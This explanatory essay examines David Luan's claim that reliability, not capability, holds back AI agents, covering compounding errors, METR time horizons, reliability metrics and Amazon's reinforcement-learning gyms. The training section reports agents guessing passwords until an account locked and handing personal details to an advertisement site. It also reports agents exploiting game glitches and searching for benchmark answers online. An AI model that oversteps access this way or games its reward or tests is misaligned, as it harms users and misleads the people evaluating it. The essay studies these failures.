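# David Luan on reliability as the bottleneck for deploying AI agents

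## Luan's argument and how it changed from Adept to Amazon

David Luan is an AI researcher and executive who has worked on AI agents since 2022, first at Adept, a company he co-founded, and later at Amazon. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out the steps to reach it, in software or in the physical world. Luan has argued for years that unreliability holds agents back more than lack of ability. Agents can already do a good deal of office work some of the time, but companies want it done right nearly every time, and he thinks most won't use agents until they get that.

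Luan worked on large language models before he turned to agents. As a student he started Dextro, a video-recognition company, and after Axon bought it he directed AI there. He joined OpenAI as roughly its thirtieth employee and, according to Masters of Scale's *David Luan*, was its vice president of engineering from 2017 to 2020, when it released GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then led Google's language-model effort and co-led its Google Brain research group. He co-founded Adept in January 2022. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) reported the company's public debut that April, with $65 million from investors. In June 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Adept*, Amazon hired Luan, several co-founders and other staff, and licensed Adept's technology without buying the company. At Amazon he headed a San Francisco lab for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which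 he defines as a model that can do anything a person can do on a computer. He left in February 2026.

Here, a step is one action by the agent, such as a click, a typed entry or a call to another program. A workflow is the whole sequence of steps that completes a task, and the end-to-end success rate is the share of workflows that the agent completes correctly. An agent that gets nineteen steps right and the twentieth wrong has failed that workflow. Luan's own definition of an agent includes correctness. He said in March 2024, on the Latent Space podcast episode *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, that you give an agent a goal and it gets the workflow done correctly in the minimum number of steps.

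Luan also refers repeatedly to two training methods. Behavioral cloning trains a model to imitate recorded human behavior, and Luan counts predicting the next word of human text as an example. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to success.

### The argument

Luan makes his case in interviews, in pieces. Put in order, it runs:

1. Agents that look impressive in demonstrations fail often when people try them.
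2. Businesses cannot use a tool that fails often.
3. Even a rare error, if it is serious enough, ends a user's trust.
4. So reliability, more than capability, limits how widely people adopt agents.

Luan has repeatedly said that agents work about 60% of the time. He told Latent Space that a lot of cool demos had come out since Adept's first one, but that when you play with them you find they work 60% of the time. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, he gave Heath the same figure as the average for competing products. It had apparently not changed in the seventeen months between the two interviews, despite fast progress. In the Decoder interview, Luan also described agents that fail one time in three and agents that work one time in three. VentureBeat reported in March 2025 that Amazon estimated agents typically succeeded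 on 30% to 60% of multi-step browser tasks, which puts Luan's average at the top of his employer's range.

Luan's numbers are figures of speech, and they support little more precise than the claim that agents failed a lot in 2024 and 2025. He was also selling reliability in both jobs. Adept pitched dependable automation to large companies, and Amazon put reliability at the center of its launch of Nova Act, the browser agent that Luan's lab built. That doesn't make him wrong, and he had seen more customers try agents than most of his critics had.

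Luan's best example for the claim about businesses is an Adept customer whose workflow ended with a truck going somewhere. If the agent works 60% of the time, he said, you are "just blowing money and poor truck drivers going places". He said enterprises can't use anything short of "the nines", engineers' shorthand for success rates such as 99% or 99.9%.

Luan illustrated the claim about trust with two examples. In February 2025, on the investment firm Redpoint's podcast (Unsupervised Learning's *David Luan* (2025)), he recalled that invoice processing had been one of Adept's early uses. He said that if one time in seven the agent deletes a third of your entries in QuickBooks, an accounting program, you'll never use it again. By the Nova Act launch in March, his example was an agent that is asked to update a record in Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records, and one time in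 ten deletes the database instead. All three stories, including the one about the truck, are hypothetical, though the workflows may have been real.

Luan's conclusion that reliability matters more than capability holds up better as a claim about the problems buyers run into than as a diagnosis of what is wrong inside the model. Capability here is most naturally read as whether an agent can do a task at all, and reliability as how often it does. An agent that books the right flight on six tries out of ten is then capable but unreliable. Luan has blurred this distinction, though. When the host of Unsupervised Learning asked what milestone he was waiting for, he described a training recipe to which he could hand any task, then come back days later and find the agent 100% successful at it. He contrasted that with people squeezing out another five percentage points of reliability. By that standard,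 an agent that fails four times in ten hasn't properly learned the task, and its unreliability is a gap in ability.

Luan also sees obstacles other than reliability. In the same interview he predicted that even very capable AI would spread slowly, because people, company processes and social acceptance would hold it up. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a system makes some other part the bottleneck. He also complained that chat is a poor way to get work out of an agent. A fair summary of his view is that reliability is the bottleneck now and others will follow.

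### Failures that stop and failures that slip through

The claim about trust is the weakest, at least as Luan supports it. The failures in his examples are both frequent and severe. They happen one time in seven or one time in ten, and deleting the books is close to the worst thing an accounting agent could do. We therefore can't tell from his examples whether the frequency or the damage drives the user away.

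An invented example shows the difference between them. Suppose an agent saves a clerk five minutes whenever it updates a record correctly. When it fails, it stops and reports that it is stuck, and the clerk loses one minute before doing the update by hand as usual. That agent saves time overall if it fails less than five times in six. Suppose instead that each failure wipes the database, and restoring it takes a forty-hour week. The agent must then fail less than once in 481 runs to save any time, and few managers would accept a rate close to that limit. The task and the benefit are the same in both cases, but the tolerable failure rate is about 400 times lower in the second.

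Luan had pointed out this difference a year before the deletion stories. He told Latent Space that "a good chunk of the time" a failing agent just doesn't execute the task, rather than producing a wrong result. The run ends, "and the agent knows it", and a person then takes over. He thought this was an advantage over ordinary text generation, where a model gives an answer whether or not it has a good one.

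He was describing a detected failure, in which the agent notices that something has gone wrong and stops or asks for help. This is usually what happens when a login page won't load or a button is missing. A silent failure is an error that the agent does not notice or report. For example, a supplier might appear twice in a company's records under similar names, and the agent might pay the wrong one. The form accepts the entry, the next screen loads, and the agent reports success. Nobody finds out until the unpaid supplier complains. A truck driving to the wrong address is also a silent failure, because every step in the software went through.

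This is hard to reconcile with the deletions. If failing agents mostly stopped and said so, a 90% success rate would be only a nuisance. The two accounts could both be true if "a good chunk" means that most failures are harmless stops and the rest do the damage. It may also matter which agents he had in mind. Adept's ran inside guardrails for particular customers, whereas by 2025 he was talking about general-purpose agents and how models trained only by imitation act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Either way, the argument depends on what share of failures do damage, and Luan gave no figures for that.

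The experience of Luan's customers suggests that failures damage trust mainly when they are hard to catch or fix. In August 2025 he told Heath that several enterprises had deployed Nova Act and were seeing reliability of 95% or better. They kept using it, even though that rate allows up to one failure in twenty. If one failure in ten ends trust regardless of its kind, one in twenty should strain it badly. More probably, most of those failures were easy to catch and fix.

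So Luan's claim about trust should be narrower. Harmful errors that go unnoticed drive users away, while errors that are caught mostly waste time. A developer could therefore make an agent usable without raising its success rate, by getting it to notice more of its mistakes before they do harm. Luan seems to partly accept this. He told Unsupervised Learning that one of the things an agent has to learn is that "the delete button is probably dangerous".

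### From demonstration to research problem

In 2022, Luan's public case for agents was mostly about what they could do. That September, Adept released ACT-1, a model built to operate a web browser. In the demonstration, it looked for a house on the property site Redfin and worked in Google Sheets. Luan later said the core question had been whether you could teach a large model to operate a computer at all. He recalled that when Adept started, the public had no notion of agents and still thought of everything as a chatbot.

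By March 2024 Luan was speaking as a supplier. Adept sold to Fortune 500 companies and large startups, had no room for more customers that quarter, and had chosen to "prioritize reliability over all else". It planned to keep raising what Luan called the level of abstraction, meaning roughly how much of a job you can hand over in one instruction, while holding to "an insanely high reliability standard". "Click this button" is low, "process this month's invoices" is much higher, and the top of Adept's scale was an "AI employee". What Adept learned from customers at one level would help it reach the next. In this account, reliability was a condition of sale because it turned the research into something customers wanted.

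Luan named some mundane causes of failure at that stage. Companies do the same job in different ways, so the models needed guardrails that spelled out what each customer expected. A fair share of failures also had little to do with the model's judgment. The tools it used to read the screen and click were so unreliable that a person using them would have failed too.

*AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) appeared three months after that interview, and before the month was out Luan was on his way to Amazon. He later told Heath that staying at the frontier of AI required enormous computing power. He did not like the alternatives, which were selling only small models to enterprises or sending engineers out to set up agents on top of someone else's model. He wanted to solve the "four crucial remaining research problems" before AGI, each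 of which, he said, would need a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. His position had changed considerably since he told Latent Space, with evident pride, that Adept was an enterprise company.

At Amazon, Luan came to treat reliability as a research problem. In February 2025 he called OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, "super impressive", but said that it and Anthropic's rival tool had very low end-to-end reliability and needed a lot of intervention. Businesses didn't yet trust such agents in a "fire-and-forget" way. The hard part was teaching an agent to plan, backtrack and foresee the consequences of its actions. His lab tried to solve this by moving from imitation toward trial and error in simulated software.

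By August Luan had also broadened the claim from a rule for running one company to an explanation for the whole industry. He told Heath that "the reliability bottleneck" was why agents weren't more widely adopted across the field. Luan would probably dispute that anything had changed, since in the same conversation he described both Adept and Amazon as building "normcore agents", plain ones that do dull workflows dependably. That description is fair for Adept in 2024, but it is harder to apply to a house-hunting demo.

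His remarks on self-driving cars show the shift. In 2024 he said that his number one goal was for agents not to develop like self-driving cars, where engineers struggle for years to reach a couple of widely spaced milestones. He wanted agents that were useful early and improved through use. He added that a car driving down Highway 101 on a sunny day no longer proves anything. When the host pointed to Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Luan agreed that they were impressive but said that they had taken too long.

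In 2025 the comparison with self-driving came up again, this time to describe the state of agents. The whole field was said to be "missing that last chunk", like self-driving, which had amazing videos long before it had a product. The automatic transcript of Unsupervised Learning seems to run Luan and his host together here, so it isn't certain which of them made the comparison, but Luan accepted it. He didn't expect a thirty-year wait, though, because he thought the right tools now existed. This doesn't contradict his earlier remark. In 2024 he was warning against building something that is useless until it is nearly perfect, and by 2025 he thought general-purpose agents were in that position.

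### Departure and the closure of the lab

Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving Amazon. In his LinkedIn post, which GeekWire quoted, he wrote that with AGI so close, he would spend all his time teaching AI systems "brand new capabilities", and that he had "a bet for what's next."

The three words in Luan's farewell post are weak evidence that he changed his mind about reliability. He also took pride in deployment in the same post. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quoted him on scaling up Adept's training recipes and getting the results to customers such as Hertz and 1Password. He may have thought the recipe for reliability was known and only execution remained, or new capabilities may just be what people announce when they start something. He hasn't said publicly what the bet is, and news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no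 new company and no further statement from him.

Bryan Silverthorn, who had also come from Adept, took over the lab, according to AI Engineer. In July 2026 Amazon closed its San Francisco site during wider layoffs in its AGI organization. The company explained the layoffs by saying it was concentrating on "the initiatives that matter most for customers" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* interpreted the closure as a retreat from the race to build the most capable models, though Amazon said its frontier research would continue under the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel.

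None of this is strong evidence for or against Luan's argument. More than a dozen of the people who came from Adept had already left, while Nova Act stayed on sale and in use. GeekWire also noted that Amazon's cloud division was putting $1 billion into placing its own engineers with businesses that build agents, which is similar to the work Luan had not wanted Adept to take up.

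## How errors add up over many steps

Luan's 60% is the success rate for whole workflows, and an agent can score that low while getting nearly every step right. Suppose a workflow has n steps, the agent does each one correctly with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the job. If the result of one step doesn't affect the chances at the others, the workflow succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step therefore finishes a ten-step workflow correctly only about 60% of the time.

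In his long interviews with Latent Space, Unsupervised Learning and Heath, Luan quotes end-to-end success rates and never multiplies per-step rates, though other people who build agents do. Abhishek Das, a co-founder of the agent company Yutori, thinks the industry has "normalized unreliability" by ignoring this calculation, according to the news site Claw Times. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a twenty-step workflow succeeds 12% of the time and a fifty-step workflow 0.5% of the time.

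Luan told Heath that some companies had automated 93-step quality-assurance workflows, meaning software tests, with a single Nova Act script. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a workflow of that length about 0.006% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it would succeed 39% of the time, and with 99.9%, 91% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it must get about 99.945% of steps right, or make no more than about one mistake every 1,800 steps.

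Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* instead attributes the 93 steps to a workflow that Rackspace Technology and Alvee Health built to register people for public benefits. These may be two different workflows, but the unusual number makes it more likely that somebody misremembered one of them. Amazon gives no success rate for it either. A single error-free run would prove little, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all 93 about two times in five.

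The formula also implies that raising the end-to-end success rate from 60% to 95% requires cutting the error rate per step about tenfold, whether the workflow has ten steps or 93. Going from 95% to 99% requires another fivefold cut. The last few percentage points are much more work than they look, which is a fair argument for treating reliability as a research problem.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

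The formula treats every mistake as final, but many can be corrected. A person who opens the wrong menu can close it and carry on. Luan thinks models trained only by imitation are bad at recovering from mistakes. He said on the Unsupervised Learning podcast that early language models were "really liable to go off the rails", because they did something unpredictable as soon as they met a situation they had never seen.

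Recordings of competent people contain few mistakes, and therefore few examples of how to recover from one. If an agent trained on these recordings clicks the wrong tab, it lands on a page that the people it copied never visited at that point in the job. Its next click is then more likely to be wrong too, and another wrong click takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell (2011) show how quickly mistakes can add up for a system trained to imitate an expert. Let ε be the system's error rate in the situations that the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with a chance of at most ε at each. After it, the system may get every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes in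 total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple that number.

They also proposed a fix in which the imitator attempts the task itself, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and those corrections go into the next round of training. After enough rounds, the ceiling grows only in proportion to T, provided that the imitator can recover from a mistake quickly. For a 93-step task with an error rate of one in a thousand, the ceiling falls from 8.6 mistakes per run to about 0.1 if each mistake sets the imitator back only one step.

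These are worst cases, and they count mistakes, not failed workflows. If one mistake is enough to spoil the job, later ones don't change the success rate, so the theorem doesn't lower the pⁿ estimate. It does help explain why such a crude estimate might fit, because when an agent can't recover, slips that would have been harmless become failures. By contrast, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes would complete the 93-step workflow 91% of the time, up from 39% without repairs.

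### What the advertised rates measure

Luan and Amazon have quoted several success rates over the years, and the rates don't all measure the same thing. The last column below, calculated with the formula, shows how often an agent could make a mistake in a 93-step workflow and still reach each rate.

| Rate | Date | What it measures | Mistakes allowed over 93 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The nines" | March 2024 | Luan's minimum for enterprise customers, with no exact number | One in 9,300 steps, if he meant 99% |
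| About 60% | August 2025 | Luan's average for competing agents, on unnamed tasks | One in 180 |
| 95% or more | August 2025 | What Luan said several companies were getting from Nova Act | One in 1,800 |
| 99% or more | August 2025 | Luan's target, for dull workflows now and most computer work eventually | One in 9,300 |
| 90% | December 2025 | Amazon's rate for browser workflows that early customers built | One in 880 |

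Amazon's 90% figure originally measured single skills, which are much easier than whole tasks. When it launched Nova Act in March 2025, Amazon reported scores above 90% on internal tests of skills such as picking a date or dealing with a pop-up, and contrasted them with the 30% to 60% that leading models scored on whole browser tasks. These scores aren't directly comparable. By the formula, an agent that gets each skill right 90% of the time would complete 59% of tasks that need five skills and 31% of tasks that need eleven, almost the same range as the leading models' scores.

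By the end of the year, Amazon had begun using the 90% figure as a success rate for end-to-end workflows. Amazon (2025) called it a breakthrough in a press release, and Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* gave updating a customer record as an example of such a workflow. After Luan left, Amazon described 90% as "the threshold where automation becomes genuinely useful for enterprises".

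That is a lower bar than Luan's, because an agent that fails one run in ten has one nine of reliability (90%), and his target was two (99%). His 95% and Amazon's 90% could both be accurate, since he was talking about several companies and Amazon about a broader group. Neither has said how many runs the figures are based on, or whether a run counts as a success if a person had to step in to save it.

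The number of failures also depends on how often a process runs. Sola Systems, an automation company that uses Nova Act, told Amazon that its critical processes run hundreds of thousands of times a month and that "errors aren't acceptable". A 90% success rate would leave 10,000 failures to sort out in every 100,000 runs. Sola must be doing much better than that, or catching the failures some other way.

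### When steps depend on each other

Steps in a real workflow aren't independent, but that doesn't always mean agents do worse than the formula suggests. Claw Times concludes that they do, because a bad early assumption affects every later step. If p is an average over all the steps of real runs, though, it already includes the failures that follow the first mistake, so the formula is too pessimistic. For example, an agent that averages 90% per step on a ten-step task succeeds 35% of the time if its mistakes fall at random, but 90% of the time if they all fall in the one run out of ten that goes wrong from the start.

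The worry is justified when p comes from testing steps in isolation, because accuracy may be lower late in a long task. Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving language models a list of numbers to look up and add to a running total. The models had the plan and all the information they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and the models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were included in the input. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect of earlier mistakes, but models that reason before answering didn't show it.

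This is good evidence for Luan's picture of an agent going off the rails, but weaker evidence that imitation alone is to blame, since adding numbers is very different from operating QuickBooks. The result for reasoning models also suggests that the problem is partly specific to older models.

### Success and the length of the task

Most of the evidence on real tasks measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, because nobody agrees on what counts as a step. The research organization METR timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, but its horizon for 80% success was 15 minutes.

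The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fits these results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR's figure is 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

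On this model, an agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time could reach 99.9% only on tasks of about five seconds. METR found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take about two more years. Going from 60% to 95% on the same job would also take nearly two years. This is probably the best quantitative case for Luan's claim that agents become capable long before they become dependable.

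Horizons have grown since. The essay *Agent economics* put the best agents in METR's 2025 data at roughly two and a half to five hours. But the ratios stay the same, so an agent with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes.

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, with a parameter that equals one if the failure rate is constant and is less than one if the rate falls as the task goes on. He estimated it at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the analysis in February 2026 and concluded that agents do better than his model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

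The correction is bad news for businesses that need reliability of 99% or higher, because agents can reach it only on short tasks. With Hamilton's values, the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to between 1/110 and 1/1,160 of it.

Ord had raised another explanation for Hamilton's curve in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of a company's workflows and 90% in the other half. Over ten steps it succeeds 67% of the time on average, as if it got 96% of steps right. Over fifty steps it succeeds 48% of the time, as if it got 98.5% right. The apparent per-step rate rises because the hard workflows have already failed, even though the agent hasn't become more careful.

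In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that a horizon curve alone can't show that failure rates fall within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, given some assumptions. Zhao analyzed repeated runs in two releases of METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five most capable models in the older release, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and the rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

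A rising failure rate could mean that mistakes lead to more mistakes, as Luan describes, or that long tasks are harder per minute, and METR's data isn't enough to tell which.

### Failing at random or on the same tasks

Repeated runs also help show whether "unreliability" is the right word for agents' failures. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, which found that all of a model's attempts at a METR task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. On those tasks, at least, an agent with a 60% success rate tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than failing at every task four times in ten.

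This weakens Luan's contrast between reliability and capability, because an agent that fails a task every time isn't capable of it. It may also explain part of the gap between his 60% and his 95%. A company tries an agent on its own workflow and deploys it only if it works, so the companies that have deployed Nova Act are the ones whose workflows it suited. The 60% presumably includes failed trials as well. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if all the agents were equally good.

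A Princeton group had made a similar distinction in February 2026. As Claw Times reported, Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues objected that a single success rate can't separate an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks from one that fails unpredictably. A developer can find and fix the failures of the former, or keep it away from those tasks. The group divided reliability into four parts, with twelve measures among them:

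- **Consistency:** whether the agent gives the same result when it runs twice on the same input.
- **Robustness:** how well it copes when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how much harm its failures do.

They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that "recent capability gains have only yielded small improvements in reliability". This supports Luan's view that better models aren't automatically dependable, at least for models up to early 2026. His figures of 60%, 95% and 99% aren't supported by this finding, because they are all plain success rates, which the group was criticizing. An agent could complete 95% of its workflows and still be poor on predictability and safety if it reported the other 5% as successes.

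Luan's successor, Bryan Silverthorn, has also adopted the broader definition. According to VentureBeat's *Amazon AGI director says AI agent reliability, not capability, is blocking enterprise*, he used the same four headings at a 2026 conference and said that current evaluations often miss failures that occur in real use. He gave the example of an agent that sometimes misread serial numbers because of subtle visual changes.

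## Training agents on actions and their consequences

Luan's main remedy for unreliable agents is to change how they learn. A language model trains by predicting the next word of human text, and he thinks this teaches it what usually comes next but not why. He compared this to a cargo cult, which copies the outward form of something without understanding it. He told Heath that this kind of training is fine for chat, but that an agent must learn that "if I do X, the consequence of it is Y".

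Luan recalled on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that when he asked early language models to order a pizza, they responded as if they were Domino's employees instead of placing an order. He also argued that next-word training penalizes a model for saying anything new, because new knowledge isn't in its training text. Reinforcement learning can find new methods, but a system that started from nothing would take far too long to rediscover language or learn to file taxes. Luan therefore wanted to combine the two, so that a model would gain knowledge from text and learn the consequences of its actions through practice.

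Luan overstates his case when he says that a language model never learns why. Manuals and support forums are full of people describing what happened after they clicked something, and a model that predicts such text well probably picks some of this up. His former lab, Amazon AGI Lab, has found evidence of this. In *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* (April 2026), its researchers gave a model extra training on math and coding problems, with no web tasks, and it often did better on their internal web tests. When it had to find a page of reviews, the retrained model was more likely to work out which menus might lead there, while the original model kept scrolling and gave up.

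A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend. A model can learn from text that clicking "Save" twice might create a duplicate, but not whether it does in a particular company's accounting program when the page loads slowly.

### What Adept's models learned from

Adept's agents worked mainly through the screen, as a person does. Luan told Latent Space that calling APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was the easy part. But very few workflows have an API for every step, so an agent also has to read the screen and click. Most image models of the time were bad at reading screens because researchers had trained them mainly on photographs. Adept assembled training data that included charts, tables, invoices, receipts, PDFs and software interfaces.

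ACT-1, the model in Adept's 2022 demonstration, used a special rendering of the browser window. Fuyu, a family of models from 2023 and 2024, took in images directly, without the separate image-processing component that was common at the time. The models could therefore handle screens of different sizes without shrinking them, which matters when the important detail is a small number on an invoice. Adept trained the public versions of Fuyu on other data and did not release its office collection.

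Because its agent worked through the screen, Adept could also train on people's ordinary computer use. When a customer needed something the agent couldn't do, Adept turned that task into a test and worked on it until the agent passed. Luan was proud that these were neither academic tests nor "simulator evals". The host suggested that companies make agents reliable by making them narrower. Luan agreed that there was a trade-off between reliability and breadth, but thought most companies were far from having to choose. He wanted to set up training so that each new use case required only more data.

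Luan never thought copying people was enough. In the same interview, he described two ways to improve models further: expert demonstrations, and practice in which a lab uses computing power to generate its own data. He wanted to combine them. He called reinforcement learning from scratch a "pretty terrible way to get there quickly".

By February 2025, Luan had given human examples a smaller role. They would teach the basics of a task and show what good work looks like when there is no clear right answer. Reinforcement learning would replace paying people to label ever more data for small improvements. This change makes sense if agents trained by imitation struggle to recover from their own mistakes.

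### Practice in simulated software

Luan's lab at Amazon built what it called gyms. A gym is a simulated piece of software in which an agent practices tasks and receives a score. The name came from OpenAI Gym, an earlier collection of games and robotics exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Luan wanted to replace these toy tasks with office work. One of the tasks he mentioned to Heath was depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading an asset's cost over its useful life. With invented figures, his recipe works like this:

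1. Engineers build an imitation of an accounting program and fill it with a company's records. Other gyms resemble Salesforce or a medical-records system.
2. The model proposes a goal, such as recording March's depreciation on a van. The company paid $12,000 for the van and expects it to be worthless in five years, so the monthly amount is $200.
3. The model tries to do it. It should enter $200 as an expense and a matching $200 in the account that tracks how much value the van has lost.
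4. A judge checks the result. There should be one new entry with the right date, amounts and accounts, and nothing else should have changed.
5. If the attempt passes, the model receives a reward, and the training software makes the actions that led to it more likely.
6. The lab repeats this many times, with different goals and in different simulators.

Suppose the page is slow and the agent clicks "Save" again. The program now records $400 of depreciation, though the screen may look normal. Competent bookkeepers rarely make this mistake, so an agent that only copies them has little chance to learn what the second click does. In the gym the attempt fails, and over many attempts the agent becomes less likely to click twice.

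That doesn't prove it has learned the "true causal mechanism", as Luan put it, because it may have learned a habit that works only in that program. Trying it in unfamiliar software would show which it has learned. Gaurav Mishra, a researcher at the lab, told Amazon that skills from one simulated environment transfer to others, which is encouraging, but he gave no numbers.

Luan calls the method "self-play", after the way DeepMind trained a Go program to beat the world champion by having it play against itself. The comparison is loose, because the rules of Go determine who won and the opponent improves along with the player, while accounting has no opponent or final score. The lab must therefore decide what counts as success and keep finding tasks of the right difficulty.

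Amazon AGI Lab recommends training mainly on tasks at which the agent currently succeeds about 30% to 70% of the time, because it learns little from tasks that it always passes or always fails. For example, an agent might attempt a task eight times and learn by comparing its successes with its failures. At a 50% success rate, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time. At 99%, all eight succeed 92% of the time, leaving no failures to learn from. Going from 99% to 99.9% by practice alone would therefore be very slow.

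A lab can get around this by making easy tasks harder. *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* (Amazon Science, January 2026) describes drills for very small interactions. Agents practice on calendars that redraw mid-click and drop-down menus that seem to have changed before the system has registered the choice. They must succeed thousands of times as the timing, network and layout vary. Amazon applies Luan's phrase "normcore agents" to this training, extending it from dull workflows to the scrolling and date-picking within them.

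Amazon's example is a vacation booking, which takes hundreds of such interactions. If it takes 300 and the agent can't correct its mistakes, 99.9% accuracy on each gives a 74% chance of booking the trip correctly, and 99.99% gives 97%. So it makes sense to put a lot of effort into training agents to use date pickers, even though that skill has little value on its own.

### Unrealistic simulators and unreliable judges

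An agent can do well in a simulated gym and still fail on real software. If half the buttons in the simulator do nothing, the agent learns the one route that works and gets stuck when a real website behaves differently. But an agent training on the live web might delete data or buy expensive things, and a website redesign can make previously correct training examples wrong.

Jason Laster, the engineer who led the lab's work on gyms, argued in PodRocket's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* that simulators should reproduce every quirk of real software, and that this matters more than having thousands of basic ones. Luan, who had hoped for "a bajillion gyms", would presumably want them to be realistic too, but realistic simulators take more work, so a lab with a fixed budget can build fewer of them.

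*From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026) describes two ways an agent failed while filling in an expense form. In one early training run, the agent entered the right amount and clicked "Submit", but its session had expired and a login page appeared. It guessed passwords until the account was locked. In another run, it clicked a similar "Submit" button in an advertisement and began entering personal details on another website. The word "sponsored" was part of an image, so it was missing from the page code that the agent read alongside its screenshot.

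The lab responded by adding more of these problems to the gyms. When something breaks, the training system now passes the error to the agent instead of restarting the run, so the agent has to refresh the page, go back or ask for help. The system also penalizes dangerous actions along the way, even if the agent completes the task. In a later run, the agent avoided the advertisement and handed the login to a simulated user. This shows how practice could lead to silent failures being detected, though one good run doesn't establish a success rate.

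Engineers can only simulate problems that they know about, though. Mishra said the lab found these problems by working closely with outside partners and teams inside Amazon. Luan also expected Amazon's departments to be a good source of them, since together they do almost every kind of work that large companies do. This is close to what he did at Adept, where customers' failed tasks became tests. His preference for customer tests is consistent with training in simulators, as long as nobody treats a high simulator score as proof that the agent works for customers.

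Faulty judges are a more serious problem, because reinforcement learning makes an agent better at whatever earns the reward. Amazon warns developers that the more actions an agent can take, the more ways it has to earn the reward without completing the task. Luan gave an example of this while arguing that AI can have original ideas. At OpenAI, agents that learned to play simple online games often found ways to glitch through walls and finish levels faster. An agent using an accounting program could similarly find a way to pass the check without doing the books properly.

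Agents already take such shortcuts in tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor et al. (2026) found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving its tasks.

When Unsupervised Learning's host asked how to check work in fields without clear answers, Luan said, "I think you use the model." He reasoned that models are better at judging an answer than at producing one. Amazon Science describes a stricter method, in which software inspects the database. An agent that has to send an email passes only if exactly one new email exists and no unrelated record has changed. This method would catch the duplicate depreciation entry, but it wouldn't show whether five years was a reasonable lifetime for the van unless somebody had put the answer into the check.

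Luan thought the next advance would come from agents "without verifiable rewards", which would need a model or a person to judge more of their work. A model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent pays the wrong supplier because two have similar names, and the judge confuses them too, the payment counts as a success and training makes the mistake more likely. An agent could therefore reach Luan's milestone of 100% on any task given in training while still making mistakes that the judge misses.

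### The forecast and the general models

In August 2025 Heath asked Luan how far he was from a "GPT for RL agents" moment, a breakthrough that would do for agents what GPT had done for text. "Honestly, I think we're sub-one year," Luan said.

A year later Luan had left Amazon, and the company was still advertising reliability of just over 90%. Meanwhile, general models from other companies had become much better at using computers. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a desktop computer. By August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in an official run and the best agent system 90.2%.

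OpenAI then made computer use a main selling point of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research there, told Fortune (2026) that the company had gone from "aspirationally training for computer use" to providing real value every day. If the progress of 2026 counts as the breakthrough Luan meant, his forecast was roughly right about the industry but wrong about Amazon, leaving aside his 100% milestone.

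The harder OSWorld 2.0 shows how much was still missing. It gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the scores below, from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* and the benchmark site Steel, include that credit.

| System | Type | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General model | 77.9% |
| Simular Sai | Specialized agent system | 73.0% |
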